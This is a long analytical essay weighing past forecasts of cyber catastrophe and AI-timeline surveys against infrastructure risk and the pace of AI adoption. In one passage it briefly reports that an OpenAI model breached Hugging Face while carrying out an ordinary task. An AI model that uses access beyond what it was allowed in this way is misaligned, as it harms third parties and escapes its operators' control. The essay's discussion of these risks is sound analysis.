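Johansmeyer puts their combined cost at $5.7 billion in one place and $8–10 billion in another. Even the higher figure is only about what NotPetya alone cost, and it depends on some large judgment calls. A published estimate for MOVEit exceeded $9 billion because analysts had multiplied the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. By that method, one victim, a reinsurance company, would have lost nearly 80% of a year's premiums, but it had announced no such loss. After talking to insurance executives, Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion for MOVEit.

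Whether the Forum's respondents were right depends mostly on what "catastrophic" means. Insurers use "catastrophe" for any event that passes a modest loss threshold and affects many victims. Johansmeyer sets the threshold at $800 million, and by that standard there were four catastrophes in two years. Most people would expect a catastrophe to be much worse. The question also specified geopolitical instability as the cause, but criminals seeking money caused three of the four events and a programming error caused the other. Nobody can score the forecast because it had no resolution criteria, but it is hard to find a fair reading on which it came true.

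### "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and its critics

Leon Panetta, then the U.S. defense secretary, gave the most famous warning of the period in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech to business executives on 11 October 2012. He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, they would do several of these things at once, together with a physical attack, and the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that killed people and paralysed the nation.

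Panetta had some evidence. Intruders had already got into the control systems of American infrastructure, and two months earlier a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. But he gave no date or probability when he called this "a pre-9/11 moment". He also used the speech to urge Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill and to press companies to accept minimum security standards. His interest in these measures doesn't show that he was wrong or insincere, but it is a reason to want better evidence than the speech contained.

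The political scientist Thomas Rid had made the opposite forecast earlier that year. *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* argues that cyber war had never happened, was not happening then and was unlikely to happen in future. Rid defines war as a potentially lethal act of force that serves as a means to an end and has a political purpose. He argues that no cyberattack on record had met that definition by itself, and that politically motivated attacks were new versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion.

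These forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest. Valeriano (2013) points out in *Review Essay (No. 17)*, a review of Rid's later book, that Rid's claim is about war in the conventional sense. Rid could still be right if a criminal gang blacked out half of Europe, or if saboteurs did $100 billion of damage without using lethal force. Much of what Panetta feared was a cyberattack in support of bombs and missiles, which Rid would presumably have called an ordinary war. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who replied to Pew, thought a combined attack like this was more likely than a major attack by computer alone.

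The war in Ukraine has since provided a test, because Russia had both the skill and the motive. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* estimates the physical damage in the first year after the 2022 invasion at about $100 billion. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of all the large cyberattacks by states over 26 years at $40 billion. So far, governments that wanted to destroy infrastructure on a large scale have mostly used explosives. This supports Rid and counts against the idea that only the fear of retaliation has prevented a cyber catastrophe.

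### Whether false alarms discredit later warnings

In the autumn of 2004, before Panetta's warning, 66% of the 1,286 respondents to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) agreed that at least one "devastating attack" would hit the information network or the country's power grid within ten years. SC Media's *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!* noted that the survey did not define "devastating". The ten years ended in the autumn of 2014, just as Pew was publishing another survey in which a majority expected a major attack within about a decade.

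Johansmeyer, a sceptic, argues that this record should calm fears that "the big one" is imminent, and that money spent preparing for a Hollywood-style calamity would do more good against smaller, routine losses. Losses have also been shrinking. According to The Loop's figures, about 93% of the damage since 1998 occurred in the years up to 2008.

How much the quiet years prove depends on what the person giving the warning believed. By late 2026, fourteen years after Panetta's speech, nothing like a cyber Pearl Harbor had happened. If the annual hazard had been constant, the chance of such a quiet stretch would have been:

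| Annual hazard | Chance of 14 years without the event |
|---|---|
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

Anyone who put the risk at around 30% a year was almost certainly wrong. An answer of "moderately likely" within two years in the Forum's survey implies roughly that risk, if it meant an even chance. Someone who put the risk at 2% a year has little reason to change their mind, because a disaster would then be unlikely in any one decade but more likely than not within 50 years. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against repeated claims that disaster is imminent, but a much weaker one against the claim that it will probably come within a lifetime.

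Repeating a warning can make it less informative. Panetta had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor "many times" before the speech, according to *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (Garamone, 2012). If officials give the same warning every year, whatever the evidence, hearing it again doesn't help a listener judge whether this year is more dangerous than the last. The listener needs other evidence for that, but shouldn't conclude from the repetition that the danger is small.

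Another reply is that warnings prompt people to prepare, which prevents the predicted disaster. This is probably partly true. Panetta's bill never passed, but President Obama issued an executive order on the security of critical infrastructure four months after the speech. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) found that the share of large organisations reporting inadequate defences had nearly halved since 2022, while the share among small ones had risen sevenfold, to 35%. These figures are self-assessments, and they don't show that warnings caused the improvement or that the improvement prevented a catastrophe.

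If used carelessly, this reply also makes a warning impossible to refute, since a disaster would prove it right and the absence of one would prove that it worked. Anyone who defends their warning this way should be able to name a specific defence built in response and an attack that it stopped. Valeriano raises the opposite possibility, that exaggerated warnings increase the danger by leading governments to build cyber armies, which frighten their rivals into doing the same.

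The record is also too short to show much about the worst cases. Johansmeyer describes two scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London commissioned. In one, a cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the other, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer puts little trust in such figures because they are extrapolated so far from so little data. But the shortage of data also limits the sceptics' case, because 24 events in under 30 years cannot rule out something that happens once a century.

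All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, and David Clark's answer to Pew gives a reason to doubt that. If the main protection has been that the people who want to cause a catastrophe don't know how, then the years without one are reassuring only as long as those people still lack the skills. The warnings of 2026 are largely about AI giving them those skills.

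## AI researchers who said the danger was decades away

While security experts were warning of a major cyberattack, some of the best-known people in AI were telling the public that dangerous AI was a long way off. Large surveys of their colleagues seemed to agree, putting human-level AI around the middle of the century. Neither the statements nor the surveys were about infrastructure, so using them to predict when an infrastructure disaster will happen requires an assumption the researchers did not supply.

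### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an early 2015 interview, published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be overcrowded one day, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know which. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him telling a conference audience a year later, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

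Ng pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Even if he was right, that doesn't show how long the new ideas will take to arrive. The interviewer had asked what AI might be like in 40 years, and noted that Ng had not answered.

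Work on a danger may need to start now even if the danger is distant. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still called for safety research to begin at once, on the grounds that the research would take several decades. If the danger is 40 years away and the preparation takes 30, the preparation has to start within ten years.

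Ng worried more about machines taking people's jobs, and neither he nor the journalist mentioned hackers or power grids in the interview.

In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts was more cautious. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), was the first from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, a project to assess AI at intervals for a century. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to "in the near future".

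AI100's *2016 Report* (2016) used the terms "imminent" and "the near future", neither of which means decades. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, told a reporter that he agreed with the report's sentence on whether AI was an imminent threat, according to an article that the website gotcha! reposted. He still wondered whether the report was too rosy. The panel's task was to consider AI in a typical North American city up to 2030, not infrastructure specifically. The eight areas it chose include transport and healthcare, but not electricity, water or finance.

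### A poll of 80 senior researchers

Oren Etzioni, a member of the Stanford panel, ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In March 2016 he had the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, send one question to 193 of its fellows, people honoured for a long record in the field. The question quoted the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019).

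| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published these figures in an *MIT Technology Review* article. According to its subtitle, few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". He reasoned that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that anyone who chose a later date was not worried.

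In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years", so he knew how misleading the answers could be. He and Dafoe argued that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also argued that if a catastrophe is serious enough, a wait of more than 25 years is no reason to ignore it, as with climate change.

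They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked about the danger directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. Among the highly cited AI researchers who answered, more than half saw at least a 15% chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. So the two polls largely agreed about dates, with most respondents in both expecting a long wait, but many of those in Bostrom's were worried anyway.

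Dafoe and Russell's historical example is weaker. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens, since people remember Rutherford's remark because it failed so quickly.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for an insulting anonymous quotation about Bostrom and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend inferring "not a threat" from "more than 25 years". He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

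### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

Etzioni's survey offered four options, one of which covered both a wait of 26 years and a wait of 500. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run larger surveys that ask for probabilities and dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, from 2016. It went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The second survey, in 2022, went to about half of those publishing at the same two conferences, and the third, in October 2023, went to authors from six conferences and journals.

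All three surveys covered two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The later surveys also included an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable even if only people still do it.

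The first definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do only "most human professions" as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used another definition, "every or almost every task", in a 2019 survey. Because the definitions differ, the dates from these surveys shouldn't be plotted as a single trend.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the three rounds:

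| Survey | People who replied | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates come from averaging the researchers' forecasts, although news reports tend to treat them as a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three points, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The table gives the years when the average curve reaches 10% and 50%. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average reaches 50% in 2040, even though neither thinks the odds are even.

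The averages combine widely different forecasts. In 2016, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Forecasts did not clearly differ by respondents' seniority or citation count.

### Two questions that should have the same answer

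In 2023 the respondents expected full automation to become feasible 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap should be much smaller. Jobs, such as a surgeon's, consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job that way too. Full automation should therefore become feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or soon afterwards if combining the tasks is difficult in itself.

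Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The answers about one job contain a similar contradiction. In 2016 North American respondents gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 74 years, but even odds that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 124 years.

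Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the later surveys, that they don't know the reason. The paper and the earlier preprint offer several possible explanations. People who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind its awkward parts in a way that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

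Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war or a ban on AI could cause delays, but this would explain the whole gap only if researchers expected enough disruption to move the even-odds date by seven decades, and few have said they do. The list of jobs seems a more likely cause, and a survey could test this by giving some respondents the same list before asking about tasks.

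A writer can truthfully give either 2047 or 2116 as the 2023 survey's forecast. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported both and attributed the difference to a long lag between technical feasibility and social change, although respondents were supposed to leave that lag out of their answers.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probability for each. Both methods produce points on a curve of probability over time, so a perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve either way.

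In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence put a 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, while the answers of those asked for the probability by a given year reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. Respondents asked for years also gave earlier dates in 2016 and 2022.

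People asked for the probability of an event within ten or twenty years may give a low number out of caution, while people asked for the year by which it is 90% likely may feel obliged to pick one they can imagine. Nobody has established this, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form of question gives more accurate answers. They average the two, which is reasonable when neither is known to be better, but the average could still be far from the truth.

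They count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of all such forecasts. If a change of wording that should make no difference moves the answer by 17 years, many respondents probably had no firm date in mind before they read the question.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The date researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the 2022 survey, and the forecast most likely moved because researchers were surprised by how good they were.

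The change was too large to be sampling error. Inviting people from more conferences didn't cause it either, since authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Even the question framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay, and the date by which researchers gave AI even odds of doing each one moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, it moved later. If researchers had moved the final milestone by thirteen years because they had revised their forecasts for the steps leading to it, the task dates should have changed more. Researchers may instead have changed their general impression of how fast AI was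 progressing, which affects forecasts for a vague, distant milestone more than those for a definite, nearby one.

A good forecast should change only in response to surprises, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year ought to move it earlier now. Surprises over about fourteen months cut the remaining wait by more than a third, so it is unwise to treat 2047 as accurate to within a decade in either direction.

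The forecast date moved by 13 years during the year of ChatGPT, but the wording of the question made a larger difference. The date differed by 17 years depending on whether researchers named years or probabilities, and by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations.

Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on 31 October 2025 that she had run a fourth round of the survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". The journal version of the earlier rounds had appeared that month, and PYMNTS presented it as a new survey, so readers in late 2025 could easily have mistaken answers from October 2023 for current opinion.

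### Always 15 to 25 years away

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 statements about AI, dating back to 1950, from computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and others. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or enough information to work one out.

More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. People made such predictions in the 1960s, when that meant the 1980s, and others made them in the 2000s. That range is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to make the subject seem important, but far enough away that they will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

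Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', and that both looked like old predictions that had already failed. If true, this would be a strong reason to ignore what AI researchers say about dates. But in 2016 AI Impacts went back to the data and found that it had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column for how each person had reached their prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority".

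When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists expected it about as soon as the general AI researchers, and most other people expected it later. This removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, because people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

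AI Impacts also found that dates from surveys tend to be roughly a decade later than those in predictions people volunteer in public. This may be because people who expect something dramatic soon have more reason to write about it. Surveys also include some people who would never have written an article.

The cluster did not depend on the misread column, and it is a reason for caution about the Grace surveys. Their forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023, which moved it into the range that people have been choosing since the middle of the last century. This may be a coincidence, because the respondents in 2023 had seen real progress that the predictors of the 1960s had not. But people with no idea when it will arrive might also say "about 24 years".

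### From human-level AI to a catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe through blackouts, failed payments or poisoned water without reaching human level. Such a catastrophe could therefore come sooner, even if the surveys were right that machines will not beat people at every task until the 2040s or later.

This argument fails most clearly for accidents, which depend more on how much operators let a system control than on how intelligent it is. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, crashed millions of computers in 2024 although it had no intelligence.

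For attacks, the respondents' forecasts contradict the assumption. One task in the 2023 survey was to find and patch a security flaw, without human help, in an open-source program with more than 100,000 users. The researchers gave this at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, well before 2047. A system that can find a flaw to repair it can also find one for a criminal, although exploiting the flaw takes further work. The respondents expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. The date for high-level machine intelligence depends on the slowest skills, because "every task" includes the wiring, but a gang that wants to shut down a hospital needs only a few of the skills expected sooner.

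Many of the same researchers were worried about misuse. When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The figure is not a probability, since some may have meant that this was likely and others that it would be terrible if it happened. But it is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will be safe until it can do everything.

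The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to damage that no one ordered. Ng and the Stanford panel were thinking of machines with aims of their own, which may need very broad abilities to pursue those aims against determined human opposition. But an AI agent can do harm while carrying out an ordinary task without being evil or better than people at everything. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was far from meeting the surveys' definition.

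Someone could defend the inference by arguing that narrow AI will cause only limited damage, because people will still be able to outthink it and repair what it breaks. That argument has some force if the threshold is human extinction, which is what many of the researchers had in mind, but much less if it is 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage even though the people fighting it were all much smarter than the program.

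"Decades away" would be a poor summary of what the researchers believed, even if only human-level AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If it hasn't already arrived, that implies a chance of about 2.6% each year until 2027 and about 2.9% each year from then until 2047. The forecast therefore looks more like a modest chance every year from the start than a long safe period followed by a dangerous one. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

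None of this makes an infrastructure catastrophe imminent. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 also can't simply assume a catastrophe will happen that year. An accident, for example, depends partly on when operators put AI in charge of something important, and Grace's respondents were told to ignore adoption.

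## The argument that slow adoption delays the danger

Surveys that ask only what will be feasible leave out adoption, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect to be slow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the strongest current case that AI will change the world over decades. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will set the pace of change, as they did with earlier technologies, however fast the models improve. They don't mean that AI is minor, and they compare it to electricity.

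### From a new method to a changed industry

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and is the only stage that a laboratory breakthrough speeds up. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and laws adapt.

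The argument's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts even slower progress where mistakes could do serious harm, because developers can't learn by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because each round of improvement needed experience on real roads.

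Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Their example is a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

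This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The 50 uses involve decisions about people, not machines. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when outside researchers reported its failings in 2021, so a badly flawed model had spread widely through a safety-critical industry before anyone checked it properly.

Narayanan has since added a condition to the main claim. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself (Narayanan, 2026). In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than the models' abilities do.

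### A forecast about the economy

The "decades" in the essay refer to economic and social change. In September 2025, the authors published a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explaining that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument depends on AI spreading slowly. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right values.

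They were more explicit in May 2026, a month after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. They write that the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that an attacker can do harm without "the slow process of organizational adoption".

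Narayanan and Kapoor give no date or probability for an infrastructure catastrophe, because they think such estimates have no sound basis without either similar past events or a precise model. They describe what they consider the median outcome, which is little help in judging the chance of unlikely events. Someone could share their picture of 2035 and still put the risk of a catastrophe at 2% a year. They also exclude military AI, so it is unclear how far the essay covers attacks by states, such as those the U.S. government blames for Ukraine's blackouts.

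The guide distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, long before they have learned to use it well, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest of them. But the guide's short summary of the thesis places both benefits and risks at the point when AI is deployed, so a reader who remembers that diffusion takes decades may wrongly assume the risks will take as long. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, predicted that the essay's title would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", but this misreading is not very helpful.

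### How much AI controls equipment now

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of the essay by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI Futures Project, rejects even the economic argument that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that figures for rapid adoption often count trivial uses. For example, a majority of American doctors told their professional association that they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

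A water company whose engineers draft reports with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the chatbot can't open a valve. There seems to be no public register of the power stations or waterworks that let AI operate equipment, so the evidence is fragmentary.

The best figures on adoption come from finance. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in 2024 and found that 75% used AI. Of the uses reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Card payments are a partial exception, because fraud-detection software has to approve or block a purchase before anyone can review it.

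Electric utilities have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s, while the relays that disconnect a faulty line follow fixed rules. At Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, the first generative AI tool helped staff search documents. AI has more control at some large batteries, including Hornsdale in South Australia. Tesla's trading software uses machine learning to decide when these batteries buy and sell power, and therefore when they charge and discharge. Water companies mostly seem to use AI to find leaks and predict which pipes will burst.

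Air traffic control is one of the paper's examples of slow change, because it still depends on technology from the middle of the last century. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the Federal Aviation Administration considered 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. An agency in that position is unlikely to put a language model in charge of keeping aircraft apart any time soon. Adoption has been faster on the roads, where driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities.

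Some industrial operators have moved much faster. In 2016 Google used AI to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. By 2018 it let the AI change the settings directly, within limits enforced by a local control system, and staff could take back control at any time. In 2022 an AI system ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the company later adopted it permanently. Google went from advice to control in two years rather than decades, but it had unusual advantages. It owned both the AI and the equipment, and a bad setting was more likely to overheat some servers than to kill anyone.

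In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia and several other countries published guidance that describes a similar division. Operators tend to use predictive models, which are usually narrow, close to the equipment, and language models mostly in business systems. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and want operators to keep people responsible and have a safe fallback if the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary, so it is better evidence of what the agencies want than of what operators do.

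The premise of slow adoption therefore looks mostly right, although the survey of financial firms is two years old and the other evidence is patchy. AI is used far more often to advise than to control. But advice can turn into control without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer who has accepted thousands of good recommendations probably won't check the next one carefully, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who has to approve every decision may start approving them without real scrutiny.

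### Errors by AI that operators have installed

Slow adoption protects most against accidents, because an AI controller can't black out a city if its grid company hasn't installed it. Another part of the argument is that a system must first prove itself in less important work, where people would notice if it lacked common sense.

Slow adoption should let operators catch common faults, but rare ones are much harder to find. If a controller has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any year, it has about a 5% chance of running for 3/*p* years without one. So to be 95% confident that a controller would cause a disaster less than once in 1,000 years on average, an operator would need to see it run for about 3,000 years without one.

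A thousand substations could provide enough operating experience in three years, but only if they fail independently. A thousand copies of one model facing the same heatwave are closer to a single test. A country with only one national control room could never collect enough experience this way, so its engineers would have to rely on simulations and on understanding how the controller works.

A harmless example occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis correctly treated dark signals as four-way stops thousands of times that day. But some cars first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and cars blocked the streets. The cars' ability to handle one dark signal had not shown what would happen when hundreds went dark together.

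Slow adoption still helps, because operators can learn from small failures before AI controls very much. How long it delays a catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as one. An accident costing $100 billion would probably require AI to control something very large, or the same AI to be used in a great many places. An accident that killed 50 people might require only one carelessly run chemical plant or waterworks, and the date of the first one depends on the boldest operator rather than the average one. This may be part of why forecasters surveyed in 2026 still saw infrastructure errors as a leading source of disaster.

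### Attackers need no permission, and repairs are slow

The unreliability that keeps AI out of control rooms matters much less to criminals. No grid company could accept a controller that failed 99 times in 100, but a gang that tried a tool with the same failure rate on 1,000 companies would get into about ten of them.

In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), Casey Ellis, who founded a company that pays hackers to report flaws, describes an attacker who uses AI to build and launch attacks on tens of thousands of targets over lunch. The attacks use flaws that are already public and often have a fix. He contrasts this with a computer at an unnamed airport that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. A defender needs a budget, a risk assessment and a committee's approval before changing anything.

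The rules for the North American grid show how long a careful operator may take to install a security fix. For its more important control systems, a company must check for new fixes at least every 35 days, and it then has another 35 days to install a fix or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A company can therefore follow the rules and still be without the fix 70 days after its release. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released the fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and the attack began 59 days later, on 12 May.

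Operators have good reasons for the delay. A turbine or a water pump may run continuously for months, and its controller may be decades old. Tom Afferton of the contractor Peraton points out in Cyber Focus' *How Do You Rebuild Systems That Can't Go Offline?* (2026) that security work and maintenance can interrupt service. Hurrying is also dangerous, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) lists rushed software fixes, AI attackers and years of neglect among the causes of a run of American outages in November 2026, including a nationwide halt to flights. It is too early to say how much each cause contributed.

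Water companies are also weakly supervised. In March 2023 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. In 2024 it reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected violated basic legal requirements on security and emergency planning, and that some still used default passwords.

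Slow adoption does not delay the danger from attacks and probably brings it forward, because the caution that makes operators slow to adopt AI also makes them slow to fix old flaws. The one real benefit is that staff who have not handed everything over to software can still run the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

### AI for defence and existing safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps defenders. A company can search its own systems for flaws before an attacker does, and it knows those systems better than any outsider. In their 2026 essay, they point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, yet they became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier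 transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites.

This reply works best for software whose maker can repair it remotely. A browser maker can find a flaw and send a fix to most users within days, but a fix for a turbine controller may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, even if its maker finds the flaw just as quickly. Until then, publishing the fix may mainly help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw.

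The reply also conflicts with the rest of the argument. If organisations take decades to use AI well, they will also be slow to use defensive AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They name power grids and hospitals among the under-defended systems that "will be at real risk". They consider Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, important but insufficient.

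Their other defence is the safeguards that engineers already use, such as systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong and rules that give each user only the access a task requires. An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 shows the value and the limits of these safeguards. Hackers reached the controllers used only to shut the plant down in an emergency, but an error in their code apparently triggered a safe shutdown, which led to their discovery. Without that error, they might have been able to disable the protection and then release toxic gas or cause an explosion. The hackers had no known help from AI. Safeguards that software cannot change, such as a mechanical pressure valve, would have been harder to defeat.

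### Agents that nobody at the utility installed

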